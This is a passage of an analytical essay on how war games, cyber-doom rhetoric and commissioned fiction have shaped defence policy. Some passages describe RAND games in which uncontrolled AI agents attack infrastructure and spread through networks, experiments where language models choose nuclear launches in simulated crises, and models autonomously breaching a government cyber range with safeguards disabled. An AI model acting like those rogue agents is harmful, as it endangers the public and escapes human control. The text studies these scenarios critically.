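| Reputation: other countries would condemn the United States | 8 |
| Ethics: using them would be wrong | 3 |
| Precedent: it would end the tradition of not using them | 1 |

Some games appear in more than one row. Players mentioned only deterrence in five games and only ethics in none. These records give little support to scholars who believe that a moral taboo has prevented nuclear war, although officials may have felt a revulsion they did not want to mention in front of generals.

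Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. He also points out that restraint is only surprising if the scenario gave players a reason to use nuclear weapons, and the published descriptions are often too short to show whether it did. One is just "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stayed out, the players' restraint would need no special explanation.

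This objection does not apply to another game, DETEX. Its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the American team still did not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. Because the players resisted the scenario, the result is harder to attribute to the designers. Rank or experience may also have mattered, since Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s were much less cautious than the officials.

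Players know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder or more careless than they would be in office. But during the Cuban missile crisis John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide who had also taken part in such games, remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are".

Realistic war games did not always influence policy. In 1964, American officials played two games about a war in Vietnam, Sigma I and Sigma II, in which bombing the North did not stop it from supporting the insurgency in the South. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, played in the second game that September. Five months later he still recommended a sustained bombing campaign, and President Johnson began one in March 1965.

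### RAND's "Day After" method

In the early 1990s RAND analysts developed an exercise format meant to lead directly to policy proposals. They first used it in a project for the Air Force on the spread of nuclear weapons, which *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes. Players work in groups of 6 to 12 as advisers to the president and write a memorandum at each of three steps.

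1. On "the day of", a future crisis begins, and the group recommends a response.
2. On "the day after", the crisis has become much worse, in these games because somebody has used a nuclear weapon. The group advises again.
3. On "the day before", the players return to the present and propose policies that might prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

In the third step, officials who have spent hours in an imagined disaster write recommendations for the real government. The exercise makes a neglected problem vivid, but it also encourages players to prepare for that particular disaster, and they do not spend the same hours on any other.

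Millot and colleagues considered having a second team play the new nuclear power. They decided against it because each game might then have gone differently, making the groups hard to compare. With a scripted opponent, every group faced the same events, but none could learn whether a threat or a concession would have changed the opponent's actions.

Players gave different advice in the four scenarios. In the scenarios about the breakup of the Soviet Union and a war in South Asia, most leaned against American intervention. In those about the Middle East and Korea, where they saw vital American interests at stake, most favoured military action but strongly preferred to avoid nuclear weapons. Millot and colleagues did not claim that their 239 players were a statistical sample, but they believed they had found the main schools of thought in Washington. They also told the Air Force that air power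 was "uniquely suited" to the missions the exercises implied. That may have been true, but the Air Force was paying for the study, and 71 of the players worked for its headquarters staff or for RAND.

In January 1995 the Pentagon set up a board on information warfare, meaning attacks on and through computer networks, and asked RAND to help define the problem. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) report in *Strategic Information Warfare* that they ran an exercise called "The Day After... in Cyberspace" six times in the first half of 1995. In its scenario, set in 2000, Iran threatens Saudi Arabia, and as American forces prepare to deploy, computer and telephone systems begin to fail in the United States and abroad.

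RAND's designers considered scenarios about China, Russia and Mexico but chose the Persian Gulf because senior players already knew the region and would find the crisis credible. The Pentagon had also asked them to concentrate on defence, and Molander and colleagues judged that the China scenario would be more likely to lead players to discuss American cyberattacks. They acknowledged deliberately packing the most serious threats they had found into one short period.

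Players almost always came to see the danger as greater as the exercise went on. The designers said the same had happened to them as they learned about the subject. Learning is one plausible explanation, since many officials knew very little about computer networks in 1995. But a story of one severe attack after another would probably alarm people even if such attacks were unlikely. The exercise had no comparison group that spent the same hours on a milder story or a technical briefing.

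Players widely agreed that someone in the president's office should lead the government's response. They also liked the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a set of systems and rules that would keep the country running during an attack. The designers had put that idea into the exercise, so its popularity doesn't show that players would have thought of it on their own. In their shorter account, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), Molander and colleagues wrote that the players also did not want to overreact to a largely hypothetical problem.

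In March 1996, about 60 people played a second version of the exercise to suggest research for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, according to a description of RAND's *An Exploration of Cyberspace Security R&D Investment Strategies for DARPA* (1996). The next month, Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996) reported on the exercise's "seemingly fanciful" scenarios.

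In May 1998 President Clinton created the post of national coordinator for infrastructure protection and counter-terrorism on the National Security Council staff, much as the players had recommended. RAND's exercise may have helped, but the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995 had already led the government to review the safety of power, telephone and other essential systems. A presidential commission then studied the subject for more than a year. The Pentagon had also set up its board out of concern before the exercise, so the exercise did more to define the problem than to draw the government's attention to it.

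### Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise

From 9 to 13 June 1997, the Pentagon tested its defences against real attempts to break in, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. An NSA team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba who wanted to force a change in American policy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of declassified briefing slides, separates the attacks into two kinds.

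The team simulated attacks on electric power and emergency telephone lines, based on weaknesses that officials had assessed beforehand, but its attacks on military networks were real. Team members used common hacking tools to get into many Pentagon computers, change and remove data, and interrupt email. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) quotes the team's chief targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, as saying that the defenders were "on the run by the third day" and that the attackers had used only about 30 per cent of what they could have. The scenario also included physical attacks, such as the hijacking of a ship.

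Martelle writes that the team showed it could compromise civilian infrastructure. The slides support that claim only weakly, because nobody tried to turn off a power station. The evidence about military networks is far better than a seminar game could provide, because the team attacked the defenders' actual computers and no umpire had to guess whether an attack worked.

According to the Joint Chiefs' slides, the exercise also showed that the Pentagon had no structure or process to coordinate the defence of its own systems, and that officials had great difficulty identifying an attacker. Martelle says the exercise led directly to the creation in December 1998 of a joint task force for computer network defence, which after several reorganisations became part of US Cyber Command.

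The rival explanation is a real attack, which officials called Solar Sunrise. For most of February 1998, intruders broke into military computers through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. The United States was preparing for possible military action in the Persian Gulf, and officials considered whether the intrusions were part of a coordinated attack. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California. Israeli police later arrested a third hacker, who may have tutored them.

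According to the Joint Chiefs' slides, Solar Sunrise confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver and showed the need for a standing response team. The Pentagon created the task force eighteen months after the exercise and ten months after the intrusions. Most likely the exercise showed that such an organisation was missing, and the real attack made it hard to delay creating one. Some of the people who have pressed for the release of the exercise's records led the attacking team or commanded the new task force, so they have an understandable interest in the exercise's reputation. The slides are independent of those later efforts and show that officials linked the two events at the time.

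Solar Sunrise supported the exercise's finding that defences were weak and responsibilities confused, but not its story about hostile governments. The bomber studies of the 1950s were likewise right that the bases were vulnerable but overestimated the enemy's forces.

### One number in Dark Winter

Most of the catastrophe in Dark Winter, the smallpox exercise of June 2001, came from the assumption that each case would lead to ten more. The designers took this figure from European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 that began when travellers brought the disease back. The exercise started with 3,000 infections in three cities, so three further rounds of infection give 3,000 × 10³, or 3 million, which was the worst case that players heard about.

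Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention objected that past outbreaks had usually produced fewer than two new infections per case. Their own model, published in 2001, assumed three. At that rate the last round has 3,000 × 3³, or 81,000 cases, about one thirty-seventh as many as at a rate of ten. The designers replied that few Americans still had immunity and that the European outbreaks were a reasonable guide to what might happen before doctors recognised the disease. Ten was therefore defensible as a severe case but a poor basis for judging how large an outbreak to expect, and the players could not see how much depended on it.

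Randall Larsen, one of the organisers of Dark Winter, recalled briefing Vice President Dick Cheney on the exercise nine days after the 11 September 2001 attacks. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million troops and a similar number of civilian health workers against smallpox. A year later, fewer than 40,000 civilians had received the vaccine, partly because it had side effects and no smallpox appeared. The exercise had reached people close to the decision, but the government had strong reasons to act without it. Letters containing anthrax had killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001, and officials suspected that Iraq had kept samples of the smallpox virus.

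### Games about AI

In 2025 RAND adapted the "Day After" method to artificial general intelligence. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and said the aim was "not prediction but preparedness". The total has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. The case for such games is that governments often foresee a trend but fail to plan for the crisis it brings. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, describe Washington's experience with the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in these terms.

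*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players act as the president's senior national security advisers. Each game takes two hours and needs no preparation. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through networks around the world.

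The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so they looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They also doubted that the government could shut down computer-controlled systems on a large scale. Some players in the 1995 cyberspace exercise had the same doubt about the infrastructure of their time.

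In the second turn, players learn the answer to the question that had troubled them most. In a real crisis, officials might have to act for weeks on conflicting evidence, and some might never accept that an AI had acted alone. RAND's designers chose to emphasise the loss of control over AI, so the game cannot be used to estimate how likely that is. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, and only seven were current or former senior officials. In the original method, players also returned to the present to consider what could have prevented the crisis, but RAND included this step in only some runs of its AGI games.

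RAND funded the work partly with gifts, including some from donors known for their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. It states that donors have no influence over its findings, but funding can still affect which scenarios are played.

In a second scenario, Two Moonshots, China starts a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months, and an American company then says it has already done so and asks for government help. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, over six runs, players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Much of this disagreement apparently predated the game, and both groups could find support for their views in the same scenario.

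These reports tend to end with requests for new government capabilities. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), whose scenario is called Viral Uplift, lists better biological surveillance, early warning and intelligence. Many of these would be useful in an ordinary epidemic, so they are easier to justify than measures that would help only if the scenario came true.

Members of Congress have now played as well. In July 2026, representatives considered how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a Taiwan crisis (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Their participation is evidence that lawmakers are paying attention, but it is too early to say whether legislation will follow. Games have influenced written scenarios too. AI 2027, a detailed story about a race to superintelligence,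 was informed by about 25 tabletop exercises run while it was being written.

### Why a game cannot give probabilities

The chance that a crisis leads to disaster is the chance that the crisis begins, multiplied by the chance that it then ends badly. A war game starts after the crisis has begun, so it gives no information about the first number. If a certain crisis over Taiwan would always end in nuclear war, a game about it would look the same whether the crisis had a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of happening in the next decade, even though war would be twenty times as likely in the second case.

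A few runs cannot give a precise estimate of the second number either. If four independent groups play a scenario and all four games end in war, the true rate of war among such groups could still be below one half. At a rate of 47 per cent, four wars in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The groups are rarely independent, since they share designers, briefings and often colleagues.

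Researchers can get around the shortage of runs by having language models play the war games. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses recent experiments that put models into simulated nuclear crises and produced alarming headlines. A thousand runs can measure quite precisely how often a model launches nuclear weapons, though only in the crises the designers chose. That rate would matter a great deal if a government planned to take the model's advice, but it does not estimate how often human leaders would launch.

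Finding a gap in authority takes much less evidence. One run of an exercise is enough to show that the officials responsible for a country's networks do not know who is in charge, even if the simulated crisis is unlikely. The Pentagon could check Eligible Receiver's finding against its own organisation chart.

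## Speeches and hearings: the "electronic Pearl Harbor"

Few legislators took part in RAND's cyberspace exercise or saw the results of Eligible Receiver. They learned about computer attacks mainly from speeches, hearings and magazines, where the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor", later "cyber Pearl Harbor", came up repeatedly. It means a surprise attack through computer networks that does to the whole country what Japan did to the US Pacific Fleet in 1941. It is the best-known of the cyber-doom scenarios, in which a computer attack causes damage on the scale of a war or natural disaster.

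### Schwartau, Arquilla and the Marsh commission

In June 1991 Winn Schwartau, a computer security consultant, told a House subcommittee that government and business computers were so badly protected that they were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". The Journal of Information Warfare's biographical note *Winn Schwartau* credits him with coining the term there. He published a novel about computer attacks that year, and critics later accused him of inventing the phrase to sell it.

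Robert Steele, a former spy whose praise appears with one of Schwartau's books, claimed much more for the testimony. He linked it to the White House's "subsequent establishment" of a task force on critical infrastructure, meaning essential systems such as electricity, telephones and banking. President Clinton did create a commission on that subject, but in July 1996, five years after Schwartau testified and 15 months after the Oklahoma City bombing. Officials later used Schwartau's wording, but there is little sign that he contributed anything else.

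Senator Sam Nunn took up the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1996, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Information Time Bomb* (2000). His staff on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations acknowledged in *Security in Cyberspace* (1996) that "little data has been assembled" for a reliable assessment of the threat, but called what was known "extremely disturbing". On 16 July, Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick told Nunn's subcommittee to expect a cyber equivalent of Pearl Harbor. Clinton had signed the order creating his commission the day before, so her warning helped to explain a decision he had already made.

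Magazines also published scenarios while the commission worked. Government Executive (April 1997) suggested that an attacker could turn off Detroit's electricity by guessing the power company's password. *A Farewell to Arms* (*Wired*, May 1997) opens with an international crisis in which the satellites over North America suddenly go blind, then quotes former intelligence chiefs on how vulnerable the United States was.

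John Arquilla's "The Great Cyberwar of 2002" appeared in *Wired* early in 1998. Arquilla was a RAND consultant and a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, and Heise's *Be Prepared* credits him with the term "cyberwar". His story had a large audience, but it came out about four months after the commission reported, so it cannot have influenced the findings. Arquilla later turned against the Pearl Harbor comparison, criticising it in *Foreign Policy* in 2012. He also helped to introduce a collection of essays on cyber analogies sponsored by US Cyber Command. Goldman, Arquilla and colleagues included two chapters on Pearl Harbor in it, which is evidence that the military paid attention to the comparison, though it was old by then.

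The commission, chaired by the retired Air Force general Robert Marsh, published a report in October 1997 that was less alarming than the magazines. The commissioners found no evidence of an impending attack and saw "no electronic disaster around the corner", but they warned that the ability to do harm was spreading quickly and that the country had little defence. Real incidents were still small. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace* describes a young Swedish hacker who jammed Miami's emergency telephone lines in 1997 and was fined the equivalent of $345.

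### PDD-63 and Richard Clarke

In May 1998 Clinton acted on the report with Presidential Decision Directive 63, or PDD-63. It set a goal of protecting critical infrastructure from deliberate attack within five years, assigned a lead government agency to each industry, and encouraged companies to share information about threats. It also created the coordinator's post that players in RAND's exercise had favoured. Richard Clarke, a National Security Council official who had worked on the directive, took the job.

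The route from commission to directive is well documented, but the effect of the Pearl Harbor scenario on officials' decisions is less clear. Government interest in computer security went back at least to NSDD-145 in 1984, and by 1998 officials also had the results of Eligible Receiver and the Solar Sunrise intrusions. Legislators still had the Oklahoma City bombing in mind too. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1998, one speaker warned against waiting for "an electronic Pearl Harbor or Oklahoma City". The scenario probably helped keep computer security on the agenda by making weak passwords seem like a threat to national survival, but the measures in PDD-63 came from the commission's study of how each industry worked.

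The first serious rebuttal, George Smith's *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, appeared the same year in Issues in Science and Technology. Smith called the government's evidence shaky and observed that the menacing scenarios had remained "only scenarios".

Clarke continued to warn of the danger after he left government. In *Cyber War* (2010), written with Robert Knake, he described an attack that in 15 minutes blacks out more than 150 American cities, sets refineries on fire, derails trains and releases clouds of chlorine. The attack kills thousands. The book had many readers in Washington, but it could not have prompted the order to create Cyber Command, which the defence secretary had given ten months before it came out. Clarke also wanted federal security rules for power companies and internet providers. He had failed to secure them while in office, and the book did not lead to them either.

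### Panetta's speech and the Senate vote

Leon Panetta, then secretary of defence, made the most prominent use of the phrase in October 2012, in a speech on a retired aircraft carrier in New York. He said attackers might derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or shut down the power grid. He warned of an attack that would "paralyze and shock the nation" (quoted in Lawson and Valeriano, 2020, *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't*).

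Panetta's speech is the easiest of the speeches to test because he wanted the Senate to pass a particular bill, on security standards for critical infrastructure. The speech affected wording all over the world but appears to have changed no votes. In August, 52 senators had voted to move the bill forward, short of the 60 needed. Five weeks after the speech, 51 did. President Obama issued an executive order in February 2013 that led to voluntary standards, but his staff had been drafting it before Panetta spoke.

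### What studies of the language found

Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton, communication scholars at the University of Utah, followed the phrase through American public debate from 1991 to 2016. *Cyber Pearl Harbor* combines a content analysis of how often and in what way texts used the phrase with a closer reading of the arguments around it. The phrase's meaning stayed much the same throughout, always centred on catastrophic physical damage. Government officials did most to spread it, and journalists usually repeated their claims without questioning them. Officials were often vague about who would carry out the attack.

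Lawson had already shown that the feared attacker kept changing while the imagined damage hardly changed. According to *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, American experts worried mainly about foreign spies in the 1980s, terrorists in the 1990s, hostile states early in 2001, terrorists again after 11 September and Saddam Hussein's Iraq in 2003. If the scenario had been based on intelligence about particular enemies, the kind of attack imagined would probably have changed with the enemy.

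He also compared cyber-doom stories with research on real disasters and the bombing of cities. Sociologists have found that people in disasters seldom panic and usually help each other, and bombing in the Second World War did not destroy civilian morale, though air power theorists had expected it to. Scenario writers, however, often assume that a society will collapse when its electricity and telephones fail. The research is a strong objection to stories about the end of civilisation, but it counts less against a story in which several thousand people die.

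Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a Swiss political scientist, studied how American governments had used "threat frames", established ways of deciding what counts as a danger and how to respond. She concluded in a 2008 book that cyber threats had risen to the top of the political agenda even though they were largely unsubstantiated. She wrote that policymakers had to avoid both "hysterical doomsday scenarios and uninformed complacency". Brito and Watkins (2012) were harsher. They compared the debate to the months before the Iraq War, when the public also could not verify the evidence, and warned that a "cyber-industrial complex" might create demand for its own products.

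Studies of this kind can establish who used a phrase, when, and whether its meaning changed, but not whether hearing it changed anyone's mind. An official who already wants a new agency has good reason to mention Pearl Harbor, and the transcript would look the same if the phrase had persuaded him. A search for the phrase also misses officials who worked on the problem without using it, and everything they discussed in secret. The same limit applies to studies of the press. Researchers who collected 535 news items about cyberterrorism from 31 outlets studied how the coverage made it look like a security threat, and deliberately did not ask whether the coverage was accurate.

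A 2008 breach explains the creation of Cyber Command better than cyber-doom scenarios do, although Lawson gave the command as one example of how such scenarios "seem to have paid off". Malicious software, which probably entered on a USB drive, spread through the US military's classified networks. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, later called this the most significant breach the military had ever suffered and a turning point in its cyber strategy. The order to create the command followed in June 2009.

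Critics of the phrase have made doubtful causal claims too. Lawson and Middleton argued in C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor?* (2019) that worry about doomsday had clouded American perceptions before Russia interfered in the 2016 election by stealing and leaking emails. They quoted the analyst James Lewis, who compared the focus on infrastructure to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. But they also mentioned that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress before the interference that a "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. The United States was still unprepared, even though at least one very senior official had not been misled.

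### The scenario and the events

The table compares six well-known cases with the scenario that Clarke and Panetta described.

| Case | What happened | How it differed from the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2007 | Floods of internet traffic disrupted the websites of banks, newspapers and ministries for about three weeks | No physical damage |
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Code that experts attribute to the United States and Israel broke about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges | Real physical damage, but at one site and with no known deaths |
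| Ukraine, December 2015 | Hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours | Engineers restored the power by hand |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian malware aimed at Ukraine spread to companies around the world and cost about $10 billion, by a White House estimate | Economic damage like that of a natural disaster, much of it probably unintended |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Criminals locked a fuel company's office computers, and it shut its pipeline for about six days and paid $4.4 million | The motive was money, and the company itself stopped the fuel |
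| Volt Typhoon, made public in 2023 | Chinese state hackers had entered American communications, energy, transport and water companies | Apparent preparation for an attack that has not come |

Scenario writers correctly predicted that code could break machines and cause blackouts, which many people doubted in the 1990s, but they overestimated the scale. If each Ukrainian customer represents three people, the 2015 attack caused at most about 4 million person-hours without electricity (225,000 customers × 3 people × 6 hours). The August 2003 blackout in North America, caused by a software fault and overgrown trees, affected about 50 million people, so it reached the same total about every five minutes.

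Much of the harm from computer attacks has come from theft, extortion and espionage. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre for 2024, including $6.6 billion from investment fraud. The figure is only a rough guide, because many victims never report and some of these crimes would have happened without computers. Financial loss is also a poor measure of the harm from espionage. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the personal records of about 22 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances.

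### Rid's objection and the replies

In "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" (2012), the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that the idea of cyber war was a mistake. Following the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, he held that an act of war must be potentially lethal, be a means of forcing an enemy to do something, and have a political purpose. No known cyberattack met all three conditions. Rid classed the political ones as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which are much older than computers. He also thought such attacks might reduce violence, because a government could use code where it would once have sent bombers.

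John Stone replied in 2013 that force can be an act of war even if it destroys only property, as when bombers hit an empty factory. This part of the dispute is about the definition of war, and a month without electricity would do the same harm whether scholars called it war or sabotage. Rid also predicted that cyber war was unlikely in the future, and so far his prediction has held up better than Panetta's warning.

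Better security has surely stopped some attacks, and defenders of the warnings can argue that governments and companies improved it because of them. But it cannot be the main reason no "electronic Pearl Harbor" has happened, because the defences were often poor. The Colonial Pipeline hackers got in with a leaked password to an old account that lacked multi-factor authentication, 23 years after PDD-63. American agencies reported in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. Governments that could have caused damage evidently chose not to, most likely because they were not at war with the United States and expected retaliation.

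Volt Typhoon also supports the stronger reply, which is that foreign hackers have since been found inside the systems the scenario writers worried about. The agencies judged that the group wanted to be able to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war. James Wirtz, who wrote one of the Pearl Harbor chapters for Cyber Command, has argued that a surprise cyberattack would come as part of a conventional military operation by a weaker country trying to achieve its aim before the United States could react. If so, years of peace without such an attack are little evidence against the scenario. However, most of the hackers' known access was to office networks, and to disrupt infrastructure they would still have had to reach the computers that control pumps and switches.

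Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the best test so far, because Russia was at war and had already caused blackouts there by hacking. Gavin Wilde cites several studies that found Russian cyberattacks overwhelmingly hit civilian and government services and had few visible links to military operations. Missiles did far more damage to the power grid than hacking did. Ukraine had spent eight years under Russian cyberattack and had help from allied governments and technology companies, so its experience supports the argument about defences better than the American record does. By 2023 the Pentagon was less attached to the old phrase, and an article in War on the Rocks praised the department's new strategy for "cyber realism".

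### AI and the hardest test network

Scenarios from the 1990s often featured a few people with laptops, but the most damaging real attacks took large teams and months of work. AI is reducing the labour required. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures this on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. In the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended range, in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

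On 1 December the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The designers had built a weak route into earlier ranges for models to find. They built none into this one, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

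| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The range had taken five months to build, and the institute had expected it to last much longer. Twelve successes in a row would happen only about one time in twenty if the true success rate were 78 per cent (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so GPT-6.2 Astra is very reliable on this network. The result also supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

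Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the safeguards that limit hacking help in public versions of the models, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though no passwords. The models started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in. A thousand attempts at $168 each would cost $168,000, a minor obstacle for a criminal group that had a model this capable without safeguards.

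Attackers are already using weaker AI tools. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen more exploitation of software flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the agency reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses involved was new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) also predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Unlike most warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor, this one has a date and can be checked at the end of 2028.

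### The outages of November 2026

For a week in November 2026, American news looked a little like Clarke's book. Microsoft's email and office software failed on the 11th. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the country for more than four hours on the 13th, the longest such halt in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments on the 16th, and Apple, Marriott and the NSA all reported failures the next day.

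The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals or other attackers had caused them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the companies also found no sign of an attack. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix, and JPMorgan Chase a software bug. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the NSA's systems had failed to restart properly after staff patched them to prevent attacks through flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find those flaws.

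A real intrusion came to light the following week, when an anonymous source told the Associated Press that hackers had broken into an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information. It caused no visible disruption, and it was unclear who the hackers were or what they had taken.

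## Commissioned stories: fiction written for defence ministries

Peter George and the screenwriters of "WarGames" wrote for the public, and officials came across their work more or less by chance. Since the early 2000s, armed forces have also commissioned fiction. Much of it is useful fiction, also called FICINT (short for "fictional intelligence"), which means stories based on real research and written to inform military or policy readers. Some clients hope the writers will think of threats their own staff have missed, while others want a story that gets people to read a report they have already written.

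### From volunteers to contractors

In the early 1990s Arlan Andrews, an engineer and science fiction writer, worked in the White House science office and found the forecasting meetings he attended conservative and mundane. He founded SIGMA, a group of science fiction writers who offered to advise the government. Andrews told The Parliament that he had to overcome "the giggle factor", so at first he admitted only writers with doctorates. By 2008 SIGMA had dropped that rule and had 35 members, according to ASIS International's *The Future of Threat Predictions* (2008). They included Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, who had earlier lobbied for missile defence through the Citizens' Advisory Council.

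SIGMA's members advised the Department of Homeland Security and spoke to the Army, the Air Force and NATO. Gizmodo's *Your Favorite SF Author Is Making the World a Safer Place* reported that they asked only for travel expenses. Such invitations show that officials paid attention to the writers, but are weak evidence that the writers influenced policy.

In the late 1990s, Canada's armed forces began a study of what war might look like in 2025, but its scenarios filled long reports that few soldiers would read. Liptak's *How the US military uses sci-fi to imagine the future of war* describes how the military hired the novelist Karl Schroeder to turn the findings into *Crisis in Zefra* (2005), a novella about Canadian peacekeepers caught in a street battle. Schroeder's job was to make the study's existing conclusions readable rather than to reach new ones.

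### "Ghost Fleet"

The success of *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel that no ministry commissioned, probably did more than anything else to create a market for commissioned defence fiction. Peter Singer, a political scientist, and August Cole, a former defence reporter, started writing it in 2013, when American officials were still mainly concerned with terrorism. In the novel, China launches a surprise attack, cripples American satellites and F-35 fighters, sinks much of the Pacific Fleet and occupies Hawaii. The book's endnotes cite sources for its technology.

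In *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, Cole and Singer say that their novel *Ghost Fleet* had more effect on policy than anything else they had written. More than 75 military and government organisations, including the White House and the CIA, invited them to give briefings. The head of the US Navy read an early copy and shared it with other admirals. They also write that one admiral's late-night reading eventually led to an investigation to fix a real weakness that the plot depended on, and that the Navy named a $3.6 billion programme for uncrewed ships "Ghost Fleet".

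The invitations are good evidence that senior officers paid attention. The programme's name is weak evidence that the novel influenced even the wording, because "ghost fleet" was already a nickname for mothballed reserve ships and suits ships without crews. The investigation would be evidence that the novel influenced a decision, but Cole and Singer identify neither the admiral nor the weakness, so outsiders can't check the story. American policy was also already moving in the same direction. President Obama had announced a shift of attention to Asia in 2011, and in November 2014, seven months before the novel came out, his defence secretary launched a programme to preserve the American lead in military technology.

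Cole and Singer cite the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave as independent support, quoting their claim that the novel "may be more effective at converting readers" than ordinary arguments. Cole and Singer omit the words "our theory indicates", which precede that claim in the fuller quotation in The Diplomat's *The Impact of Fiction on the Future of War*. Daniel and Musgrave were predicting an effect from a theory, which is much weaker support than a measured change in readers' opinions.

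### How a useful story is made

Cole's short story "Automated Valor" is a good example of the method. The British Army commissioned it, and a US naval journal published it in 2018.

1. The writer starts with the client's question. The army wanted to explore land warfare 20 years ahead.
2. The writer does the research, as for a nonfiction project. Cole drew on trends in AI, robotics, demographics, geopolitics and armoured vehicles. Interviews with specialists also help with dialogue and small cultural details.
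3. The writer removes "vaporware". Every machine in the story must exist already or be in development, and the setting should be no more than a generation or two away.
4. The writer chooses a character and puts that person in trouble. Cole's reader arrives in the middle of a battle and sees it through a 24-year-old driver whose infantry fighting vehicle is under attack.
5. The research comes in through the action. While following the driver, the reader learns of a radical change to British citizenship, fighting between China and European countries in Africa, and the possible end of NATO.

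Cole and Singer add that plans in the stories must go wrong, as they do in real wars, and that writers should cite their sources. They contrast this approach with that of the Hollywood writers whom American intelligence consulted after September 2001. In their view, those writers knew nothing about al-Qaeda and mostly produced film plots.

These rules constrain the technology in a story much more than the politics, because a source can prove that a robot exists but not that NATO will fall apart. Even the rule about technology is loose, because many weapons in development never enter service. At the end of *Ghost Fleet*, an American destroyer wins the decisive battle with an electromagnetic railgun, but the US Navy halted its railgun programme in 2021 without ever having fired one at sea.

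### Threatcasting and the Army's graphic novels

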